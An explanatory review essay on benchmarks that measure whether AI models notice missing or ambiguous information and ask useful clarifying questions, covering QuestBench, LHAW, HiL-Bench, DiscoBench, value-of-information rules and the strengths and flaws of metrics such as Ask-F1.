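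Ning considered this pattern consistent with training on data from the genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and that one bad result could be an isolated regression. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, though it trailed far behind overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did improve more broadly on Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. He expects developers to train hardest for the best-known test first and to cover more unusual cases later, as happened with coding.

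The difference in the size of the gains is weaker evidence than it seems. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human moves to model moves, so a model that goes from needing five times as many moves as people to needing twice as many rises from 4% to 25% on a level. Unless Witness uses a similar formula, the same improvement could look much smaller on Witness. The weak result on unfamiliar combinations is more relevant to whether the ability is general, but it comes from a single game.

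These Witness results also predate GPT-6 Astra, so they can't explain the larger gains that followed. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* prevents targeted practice in another way. Models choose the best move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game whose identity Epoch keeps secret. But the benchmark states the task, so a high score would not show that a model can discover a goal. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas, which is a different ability from discovering a goal.

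GPT-6 Astra tested its theories carefully in the games, but in Epoch's pilot experiment it mistook failed runs for a finding. A wrong prediction in a game soon shows on the screen, whereas in the experiment Astra had to check its work unprompted. Models have clearly become much better at working out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, but there is little evidence yet on how far this extends to situations with less feedback.

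### Goals that exploration cannot reveal

The designer of a game programs the goal that ends each level, so some sequence of moves will reveal it, and the game advances when the player reaches it. A player who guesses wrong wastes a few moves and can restart the level. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

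Some requests at work also leave part of the goal unstated. For example, a manager might ask for a sales report without naming the quarter. If the shared folder contains a report for every earlier meeting, each covering the quarter that had just ended, a model can reasonably infer that the manager wants the most recently completed quarter. A good assistant should check the folder before asking anyone, and ARC-AGI-3 rewards a related kind of exploration. ARC Prize compares its games to unfamiliar websites and internal tools, which is a fair comparison for the task of learning how such systems work.

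But suppose a director questioned the second-quarter figures over lunch, and the manager now wants a report on them. Nothing in the folder records the conversation, so only the manager knows what the report should cover. The model could read every file and become more confident in the wrong answer, because all the earlier reports suggest that the next one should cover the third quarter.

Trial and error is also a poor way to find out what the manager wants. If the model sends the team the wrong report, it can't start over the way a player of ARC-AGI-3 can restart a level. It may never learn of the mistake if the manager writes a new report without telling it. The model may also have to decide whether the manager wants anything at all, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3 knows from the prompt that there is a game to win.

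The games give a model no way to ask questions, so they can't distinguish a model that would ask the manager from one that would guess. Tests made up of complete requests have the same limitation. Measuring this difference requires tasks that can be solved only by asking, and a person or simulated user who knows the answer.

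## How underspecified tasks are built and checked

Deleting a phrase from a request does not guarantee that a model will have to ask about it. Suppose a test maker removes the quarter from the sales request. A model that overlooks the gap can still pass if the folder holds only one sales file or if the answer key accepts any quarter.

A test of whether a model notices missing information needs evidence that the information is necessary and that the model cannot guess it or look it up. Existing tests do not always rule out guessing. MediQ is a benchmark where models can ask about a patient before answering a medical question. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* reports that one fairly small model got roughly 60% to 70% of MediQ cases right from the initial, incomplete information alone, so a model may score well without asking good questions.

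Researchers supply this evidence mainly by writing problems exact enough for a program to prove what is missing, or by removing details from realistic tasks and seeing whether models start to fail.

### Proving that one value is missing

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) takes the first approach. It treats each problem as a *constraint satisfaction problem*, which consists of variables, the values each variable can take, constraints that relate the variables, the values already known, and a target variable whose value the user wants to know. In one arithmetic example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now.

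Call the number of eggs at the start *s*, the number eaten *e* and the number left *y*. The constraint is *y* = *s* − *e*, and the only known value is *e* = 1. The proof that something is missing takes two steps:

1. Look for two solutions that fit everything in the problem but give different answers. If Janet started with 6 eggs she has 5 left, and if she started with 12 she has 11. The problem is therefore underspecified.
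2. Check which unknown value would settle the answer. Asking about *e* is useless because the problem already gives it. Learning *s* fixes *y*, so one question is enough.

Li and colleagues call such a problem *1-sufficient*, because determining the target requires learning just one unknown value. The model receives the problem, a list of possible questions, and an option to answer that no question is needed. In the egg problem, it should ask how many eggs Janet had at the start. If the problem also included the fact that she started with a full box of twelve, the model should choose to ask nothing.

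The score depends only on the choice of question, so a model gets no credit for a lucky guess about the eggs. The method covers missing information but not ambiguous information. Li and colleagues place ambiguity at an earlier stage, when a reader could reasonably turn the words into variables and constraints in more than one way.

QuestBench has four sets of problems. The accuracy in the table is the best that any model achieved with any of the prompting methods.

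| Set | Problem | What is missing | Average number of options | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-Q | Use rules to decide whether a statement about an imaginary person, Alice, is true | One of Alice's properties | 38 | 49.9% |
| Planning-Q | Find the shortest way to rearrange stacked blocks | One fact about the starting arrangement | 46 | 47.3% |
| GSM-Q | School arithmetic in words | One quantity | 3.5 | 94.1% |
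| GSME-Q | The same kind of arithmetic in equations | One quantity | 3.5 | 99.3% |

A program built the logic problems by searching backwards from each statement for combinations of facts that would make it true or false. It then looked for two combinations that differed in only one fact and removed that fact. For the arithmetic sets, people translated existing problems into equations, discarded any worded too ambiguously to solve, and withheld one necessary value. Some planning problems need no question because the shortest plan is the same whatever the unknown facts are.

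The best models chose the right question on only about 40% to 50% of the logic and planning problems. They did better on the arithmetic partly because it has fewer options, and a random choice among three or four is right far more often than one among 38. The harder sets are still reasonable, since a simple program that searched up to ten steps deep chose correctly on 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems.

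### Solving a problem and knowing what to ask

Models might choose the wrong question just because the underlying problems are too hard for them. To check this, Li and colleagues restored the missing value and asked the models to solve the complete problems. They then recalculated each model's accuracy at choosing questions, using only problems where the model had solved at least one complete version.

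Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed this filter on all 1,150 logic problems but chose the right question on only 37.4% of them. It passed on 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems, and its accuracy was 53.8% on those, compared with 47.3% on the full set. The model therefore often failed to choose the right question about an incomplete problem even when it could solve the complete version.

The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can pass the filter by guessing whether the answer to a complete problem is true or false. Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the study, passed on 96% of the logic problems but almost never chose the right question. The planning result is better evidence, because a working sequence of moves is hard to guess. A plausible explanation for the planning result is that solving a complete problem requires only one plan, while choosing the right question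 requires comparing the plans for several possible starting arrangements and finding the fact on which they differ.

Models also had difficulty recognising that anything was missing. Li and colleagues gave models a mixture of complete and incomplete planning problems and let them answer "not sure". Three of the leading models did so in 0.7% to 4.6% of cases, although 41.8% of the problems lacked a necessary fact.

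These experiments ran from June 2024 to March 2025, and every model in them is now obsolete. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* has newer results on an extended version of the logic set, in which up to three facts are missing and the model asks about one at a time. GPT-5 obtained the information it needed in 100% of tasks with one fact missing and 95.5% with three missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.3% to 38.0%. The equation problems had become so easy for models that the researchers wrote a harder version.

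GPT-5's 100% is not directly comparable with the 49.9% on the original logic set. QuestBench allows one choice, whereas the newer test allows up to ten turns, and GPT-5 often kept asking after it had enough information. The prompt also states that the initial facts are insufficient, so the test measures whether a model knows what to ask but not whether it notices a gap unprompted. In a separate experiment, models had to name all the missing facts in advance. None exceeded 40% accuracy with two facts missing, or 20% with three.

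The newer test also protects against guessing by repeating each problem several times with the same wording but a different hidden answer. A model that always guesses the most likely answer will fail on the other versions. A test maker could do the same with the sales request by sending the model the same message about "the team" twice, once when the manager means the northern team and once when they mean the other one.

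Exact proofs are possible only because these problems are small and closed. Nobody can write equations that determine what a good sales report contains. QuestBench also gives the model a list of questions to choose from, while an assistant at work has to come up with its own. The problems are still useful as parts of other tests. For example, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) combines GSM-Q with complete arithmetic problems to check whether models decline to answer only when they should.

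### Removing details from a working task

In *LHAW*, Pu and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, started with realistic tasks that models can already do. They took these from the benchmarks TheAgentCompany, MCP-Atlas (which tests the use of many different software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (in which models repair real software). From MCP-Atlas and SWE-Bench Pro, they kept only tasks that every reference model had solved at least once in three attempts. TheAgentCompany's tasks were too hard for this rule, so they accepted those on which models made good partial progress.

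Gemini 3 Flash then splits each request into separate details and gives every detail two ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* is how badly the task would go if the model used the wrong value. *Guessability* is how easily a model could recover the right value by itself. The ratings combine into a priority for removal:

priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

Applied to the complete version of the sales request, the ratings might look like this:

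| Detail | Criticality | Guessability | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the northern sales team | 1 | 0 | 1 × (1 − 0) = 1 |
| From q3_sales.csv | 1 | 0.5, since the model could look in the folder | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 |
| In Word format | 0.5 | 1, if every earlier report is a Word file | 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

The mention of the northern team is the best detail to remove, because picking the wrong team would ruin the report and nothing else shows which team the manager means.

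Pu and colleagues tried three ways of removing a detail from a task. For example, one task asks for spreadsheet headers in sky blue and gives the exact colour code. They could delete the colour, replace it with vague wording ("a specific shade of blue") or use generic wording ("an appropriate color"). In a trial on 233 candidate requests from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6% after deletion, 19.2% with the vague wording and 27.5% with the generic wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague reference can lead a model to a confident but wrong assumption, while an omission may be easier to notice.

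This result is compatible with the seemingly opposite one in *AM-Bench*, where Huang and colleagues found that missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did. This is because the phrase "a specific shade of blue" leaves out the colour code just as completely as deletion does.

Deletion can also go wrong. The spreadsheet task originally required all values to be "horizontally centered in their cells". Deleting that detail left only an instruction to make sure the values "are in their cells", which is already true. The final LHAW benchmark uses only deletion, so its makers needed a way to check what each deletion had done.

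### Sorting the results into four classes

In the last step, Pu and colleagues run agents on each changed request several times, record which of the task's checkpoints the agents reach, and then assign the request to one of four classes. The first two examples in the table are invented variations on the sales request, and the other two come from LHAW.

| Class | What happens across attempts | Example |
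|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every attempt fails | "Leave out orders under $500" becomes "leave out small orders", and the model never picks the right limit |
| Divergent | Some attempts succeed and the results differ | "The northern sales team" becomes "the team", and the model sometimes picks the other one |
| Benign | Every attempt succeeds in the same way | A request for a new graduate software engineer's job description becomes a request for "a job description", and the model still writes the right one |
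| New task | Every attempt fails in the same way, but the result fits the new wording | "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users" |

Pu and colleagues discard the new tasks, since a model that lists all users has done what the request now says. Results alone cannot identify these tasks, because when every attempt fails with the same result, the request might be a new task or the model might have made the same wrong assumption each time. Another model therefore judges whether the answers complete the task as worded, without relying on anything the request doesn't state. This check matters because a test of whether models notice missing information should include gaps that mislead a model in the same way every time.

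The benchmark has 285 requests: 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Pu and colleagues chose these proportions, so a model's average score depends partly on that choice. The benign requests test whether a model asks needless questions. Without them, a model that asked about everything would look better than it is.

### What agents lost and recovered

On MCP-Atlas, the five models solved an average of 96% of the complete tasks at least once in three attempts. The average fell to about 51% with one detail removed and about 39% with two removed. Removing one detail therefore often caused failure, and removing a second made less difference. But each changed request comes from a different task, so some of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from differences between the tasks.

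Pu and colleagues then gave the agents a tool for questioning a simulated user who could reveal the removed details. They also calculated a *gain per question*, the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the total number of questions the model asked. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions on MCP-Atlas and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%, a gain of 32/186, or 0.17 points, per question.

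| Model on MCP-Atlas | Complete request | Details removed | Details removed, questions allowed | Attempts with a question | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

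All five models regained much of their lost score, but none fully recovered. Most of the recovery came from outcome-critical requests, where GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 76%, while on divergent requests it rose only from 53% to 63%. This supports the classification, at least on MCP-Atlas, because answers helped most where the missing detail had been most damaging.

Recovery was less consistent elsewhere. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the complete tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing. On TheAgentCompany, the five models' average rose from 30% to 37%, compared with 66% on the complete tasks.

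Gain per question separates models that ask useful questions from those that ask many, but it can favour a model that hardly ever asks. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure across the three benchmarks, 0.24 on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of attempts and gained 4.8 points. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points there, but only 0.04 per question. An employer who mainly wants correct work would prefer GPT-5.2's result, provided answering its questions took little effort. The measure also depends on the number of attempts, because more attempts mean more questions but do not raise the maximum gain. It is therefore suitable for comparing models within one test, but not results from tests of different sizes.

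### A gap for one model may not be a gap for another

QuestBench proves that a value is missing, and the proof holds for every model. LHAW classifies requests by what particular models did in a particular set-up, so a missing detail it classes as outcome-critical may not be essential for another model. On SWE-Bench Pro, when GPT-5.2 could not ask questions, it failed every outcome-critical request, as the definition requires, and solved all the divergent and benign ones. This suggests that its attempts determined the classes. Without asking, Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical requests, Gemini 3 Flash 39% and Gemini 3 Pro 26%.

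Running only a few attempts makes the classification less certain. If a model guesses a missing detail correctly 20% of the time, it has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row (0.8³), so the request could be classed as outcome-critical even though the model can sometimes succeed by luck. Classes also go out of date, because a newer model may find a detail in the files that older ones missed.

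Agents can also fail for reasons other than missing details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran 84 of LHAW's requests with and without the missing details. On MCP-Atlas requests that lacked a rule or limit, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in only 12% of cases, and they did no better with the complete request, so the missing detail was not what stopped them. The cause was probably the set-up, because three of the four models had solved most of the complete MCP-Atlas tasks in LHAW. But where the goal was missing, the complete request raised success from 40% to 80%. Both results come from small samples, but they show why anyone who reuses the requests should first retest the complete versions.

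Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they change only the text of the request, so a model may find the answer elsewhere. For *AM-Bench*, Huang and colleagues planned for this by also comparing the tools' descriptions and outputs to see what each version still revealed.

A more basic problem is that a detail counts as "outcome-critical" if the answer key depends on it, whether or not the user cares about it. If a manager asks for blue headers and the model picks a pleasant blue, the manager would probably be satisfied, but a check for one exact colour code would fail the work. A model that proceeds without asking may have judged correctly that the detail was too minor to interrupt anyone about. Ruling this out requires asking users which details they care about, because repeated runs by agents cannot show this.

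### Gaps that nobody planned

Ordinary benchmarks also contain underspecified questions, as Malaviya and colleagues found. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) looked for such questions in four collections of factual questions. The title question comes from one of these, Natural Questions, where the expected answer is Manchester City. GPT-4o answered Leicester City. The question does not specify the championship, the year, or whether "richest" refers to income or to the owner's wealth.

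A small language model, Qwen3-4B, labelled 3,824 questions from four collections as complete or underspecified. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA questions and 53.4% of the FRAMES questions as underspecified, with the other two collections in between. These shares are rough, because the model's labels were right only about 74% of the time on questions that people had already classified. If it wrongly flagged a quarter of complete questions, it would label 25% of a test as underspecified even when every question in the test was complete.

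GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored lower on the flagged questions than on the rest. Huang and colleagues then had each model rewrite the flagged questions to remove the gaps, and had the other model answer the new versions. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the expected answer.

| Collection | GPT-4o, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
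| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Seven of the eight scores rose, most by 9 to 20 points. The models evidently had more knowledge than their original scores reflected, but how much more is uncertain because the rewriting model had access to the correct answer and may have added hints as well as missing details. Huang and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound. They found little overlap between the words of the new questions and the answers, but a hint can help without sharing words with the answer. Rewriting some of the complete questions the same way would have shown how much of the gain came from hints.

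Some of the flagged questions also contained factual errors, which are a separate fault. One from TriviaQA asks who wrote the music known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes The Bride", and the listed answer is Mendelssohn. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered Wagner, who did write "Here Comes the Bride". The two names refer to different pieces, so the question is wrong to treat them as one.

Incomplete and faulty questions both lower the scores of models that know the facts. A model that asked a clarifying question, such as which championship the user meant, would also get almost no credit, as in *AM-Bench*.

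## How clarifying questions are scored

Ordinary benchmarks give almost no credit for clarifying questions. But if a test rewarded every question, the best strategy would be to ask about everything, so test makers have to decide which questions are worth the user's time.

### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists worked out a rule for this in the 1960s. The *value of information* of a question is the improvement a model can expect in its result from knowing the answer. The model should ask when this value exceeds the cost of asking:

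*V*(after) − *V*(now) > *c*

*V*(now) is the expected value of the model's best option given what it already knows. *V*(after) is the expected value of its best option once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by their likelihood. *c* is the penalty for asking.

Suppose the manager asks for a report for "the team", and the model assigns a 70% probability to the northern team and 30% to the southern team. The manager would lose 60 minutes to a report for the wrong team, and would spend 5 minutes answering a question. If the model doesn't ask, its best option is to write for the northern team, with an expected loss of 0.3 × 60, or 18 minutes. Asking removes that loss but takes 5 minutes, so it saves the manager 13 minutes on average.

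With two interpretations, the rule simplifies to (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the probability of the likelier interpretation and *L* is the loss from a wrong guess. In this example, the model should ask unless it is more than about 92% sure (1 − 5/60). That threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the model is choosing between two shades of blue for the headers, and the manager could change the colour in a minute. A 50% chance of error is then an expected loss of only half a minute, so the model should pick one without asking.

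A fixed rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" would get one of these cases wrong. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to confidence thresholds and has agents compare the expected gain from a question with the effort it demands of the user. In tests on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions demanded a lot of effort.

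The loss from a wrong guess also depends on how easily the user can catch and correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. The model might as well go ahead if the manager would spot the wrong team at once and it could swap the data in a minute, but it should ask if the report goes straight to the team.

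The same paper contrasts the value of information with *information gain*, which is how much a question reduces uncertainty. The two can rank questions differently. A question about two equally likely shades of blue resolves 1 bit of uncertainty, while the question about the team resolves 0.88 bits. Information gain therefore ranks the colour question higher, although the team matters far more to the manager.

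All of this assumes that the model has thought of the alternatives. If it never considers the southern team, it assigns the northern team a probability of 100%, and under the rule it shouldn't ask. Outside an experiment, it is also hard to know how much a question burdens the user. *LHAW* specified this burden in words, for example by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gain per question was higher when the user's time seemed more valuable, so the model adjusted to this burden at least roughly.

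### Gaps that appear during the work

Most tests check whether the model's questions match a list of gaps, without deducting points for each question. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) built the most detailed test of this kind, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. It has 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks, in which the model writes a query to answer a plain-English question.

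People modified the tasks to create 1,131 *blockers*, three to five per task. About 42% are missing information, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request about northern California schools that names schools in the south.

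Each blocker has one exact answer, which the model cannot guess or find in the files. Reviewers rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failure.

Many blockers become visible only after the model starts work. "Quick pit stops" may seem clear until the model opens the database and finds times in seconds but no cut-off for "quick". To confirm this, Trinh and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks without letting it inspect or query the databases. The share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself.

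The benchmark compares three conditions:

1. The model receives the answers to all the blockers at the start.
2. The model faces the blockers and has nobody to ask.
3. The model faces the blockers and has a tool for asking questions.

Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time in the first condition and reference models passed it at most 5% of the time in the second. A pass in the third condition is therefore good evidence that the model asked for what it needed.

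Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, runs the asking tool. It compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". On human-labelled questions, 97% of those it accepted were valid, and it accepted 91% of the valid ones. The fixed replies make the test repeatable, but the tool is stricter than a colleague would be. It doesn't answer questions that are too broad, and it addresses only one blocker when a question covers two.

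According to Scale Labs' rankings page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the prompt includes an instruction to ask an available, knowledgeable person about anything the model can't resolve. The test therefore measures whether a model recognises what it can't resolve when it has permission to ask, which is easier than thinking to ask unprompted.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

A model can do badly by asking too little or too much, so the benchmark measures both:

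- *Question precision* is the number of relevant questions divided by the number of questions asked.
- *Blocker recall* is the number of blockers the model resolved by asking, divided by the number of blockers in the task.
- *Ask-F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and a model asks 50 questions. Four of the questions each resolve a different blocker, so recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so a model can't make up for 46 useless questions by finding most of the blockers.

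The table shows the results on the database tasks. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
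| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |

GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude asked equally precise questions, but Codex asked only about one per task, and each task had four blockers. About 55% of its questions were relevant, so it resolved roughly 0.55 blockers per task, or 14% of the total. Gemini found nearly as many blockers as Claude but needed about 50% more questions.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that these models lack judgement about when to ask, since they could do the work once they had the information. That seems right, but Claude's fall from 91% to 39% makes its judgement look worse than it was. A single unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task, so a model can resolve most blockers and still fail most tasks. If Claude had an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts (0.612⁴) and pass 36% of tasks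 within three attempts (1 − 0.86³), close to the actual 39%.

The four models passed between 67% and 85% of the software tasks with full information, and between 1% and 9% when they had to ask for missing details. Claude had the highest pass rate when it had to ask (9.4%) but the lowest Ask-F1 (29.9%), because only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. No model resolved more than 37% of the blockers. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common engineering patterns that they fill gaps with a plausible default instead of recognising that information is missing.

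### Scores in late 2026

Newer models do much better. Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' ranking in early December 2026 with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3 and Gemini 4 Carbon 50.3. The margins of error are about four to six points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

These scores appear to be pass rates over three attempts, because the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex almost match their combined pass rates in the paper. However, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the ranking and 24 in the paper, and the difference is unexplained. Comparing models within the ranking is therefore safer. There, Anthropic's score doubled from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.2.

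By the same rough calculation as before, a model with a 77% pass rate must resolve about four in five blockers, even if it makes no other mistakes. So it is no longer generally true on this test that models don't know when to ask. But the pass rate doesn't measure how many questions a model asked. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Pass rates also depend on the instructions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) raised the pass rate of OpenAI's Codex software from 7% to 53% by telling it more forcefully to ask.

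### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is an awkward training signal because it gives only one score, at the end of a long task, so they broke it into smaller rewards. The model gained 0.3 for each question that matched a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

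A model that found four of five blockers with 50 questions would score 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8, or −2.6. If it found the same four with five questions, it would score 1.9, and if it never asked, it would score 0. In a task with four blockers, finding one is worth 0.55 (0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward), so asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of matching a blocker. That threshold is quite low, and a developer whose users disliked interruptions would need a larger penalty.

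Trinh and colleagues trained separate versions of a model on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks of either kind. Precision, recall and pass rates improved. Training only on databases also improved the model's questions about software, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller. They take this as evidence that asking clarifying questions is a general skill.

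The transfer suggests that the model learned more than facts about databases. However, both kinds of task use the same answering tool, which rewards narrow questions, and every task contains at least three blockers. A model could do better just by learning to expect several blockers and ask about them one at a time. Testing the trained model on tasks without blockers would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

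### What Ask-F1 leaves out

Ask-F1 weights every gap equally. That is reasonable in HiL-Bench, where any one blocker is enough to ruin the result, but it would be misleading for ordinary requests, where some gaps matter more than others. A model that asked about the shade of blue but not the team would get the same score as one that did the opposite.

The benchmark also counts every question as equally burdensome, even though the manager can answer "north or south?" in a second and might need a meeting to answer "what is the purpose of this report?" Combining questions can save the user time, but the benchmark discourages it because a message asking for both the team and the quarter would resolve only one of them.

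Ask-F1 also gives no credit for a sensible assumption that the model states openly. Suppose the model writes the report for the northern team, notes this at the top and attaches a southern version. If the guess was wrong, the manager loses perhaps a minute, so asking would have been a mistake under the value-of-information rule. Ask-F1 still counts this as a missed blocker. Many users would prefer this approach for quick, reversible work, though it would be a bad way to handle making a payment or deleting a file.

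The list may also omit a good question. If the model noticed that the sales office had labelled some exchanges as returns and asked about them, the tool would mark the question as irrelevant, which would lower the model's precision. The more perceptive a model is compared with the people who wrote the blockers, the more often this could happen.

Because Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, it can also give a higher score to a model that cannot finish the task than to one that can. On a task with five blockers, a model that asks one relevant question and stops has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. A model that asks 50 questions and resolves all five blockers has an Ask-F1 of only 18%, but only this second model can finish the task. Evaluators should therefore report Ask-F1 together with the pass rate and the number of questions.

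### When the answer arrives

None of these measures depends on when the model asks, although an answer is worth less once the model has done half the work on a wrong assumption. To measure how much less, Gulati and colleagues switched off the question-asking tool and inserted the missing information themselves at a chosen moment, in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

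The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model normally needed when given the complete request. Gulati and colleagues compared these runs with others in which the model had the information from the start or never received it. The study included more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of requests on which a model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark and missing detail | From the start | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
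|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was nearly as useful as learning it at the start. By 30%, most of the benefit was gone and the success rate was 50%. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the earlier work depends on the missing detail, since the goal affects almost every action and the choice of data affects only some.

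Their further conclusion that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer doesn't hold across all their results. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that received a missing goal or input 90% of the way through a task still succeeded much more often than models that never received it. The clearest harm was on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 25% when missing inputs were supplied late and 33% when they were never supplied, but this comes from only 28 combinations of request and model. Late answers probably remain useful in software because a model can edit code it has already written.

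In a separate study of 300 sessions, models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues consider these first questions too late for clarifying the goal. However, the sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information had made no clear difference. Models succeeded on only 20% of those goal tasks even when the requests were complete.

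A score that rewarded early questions would also conflict with HiL-Bench, where the model has to explore before it can see most of the gaps. A fairer measure would count how much work the model did after a gap first became visible and before it asked about it.

### Asking at the right point in a search

DiscoBench comes close to this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, wrote 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that require several searches in sequence. They divided each question into checkpoints and added 463 ambiguities across the checkpoints. For instance, a step might depend on identifying a studio's 2019 game when the studio released two that year.

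The agent should ask a question at an ambiguous checkpoint and carry on at a clear one. When it asks about the ambiguity, a simulated user supplies a clue. A program counts correct questions, missed ambiguities and needless questions, and combines the counts into a detection F1 using the same formula as Ask-F1, so asking at clear checkpoints lowers the score.

With a neutral prompt, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro scored highest, answering 43.1% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.8%. On versions without ambiguity, they scored 71.4% and 81.0%. When Tao and colleagues told models to watch for ambiguity and ask if necessary, the average detection F1 of ten models rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but their average accuracy rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Noticing more ambiguities evidently did little to help the models get through a long chain of searches.

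The benchmark also scores the questions themselves. Qwen3.6-Max had a detection F1 of 16.0%, but 89.5% of its questions led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more often, and 60.7% of its questions led to progress. Tao and colleagues conclude that knowing when to ask and asking well are separate abilities. The contrast offers some support for this, but Qwen asked fewer than 20 questions in the whole test and may have asked only in the most obvious cases.

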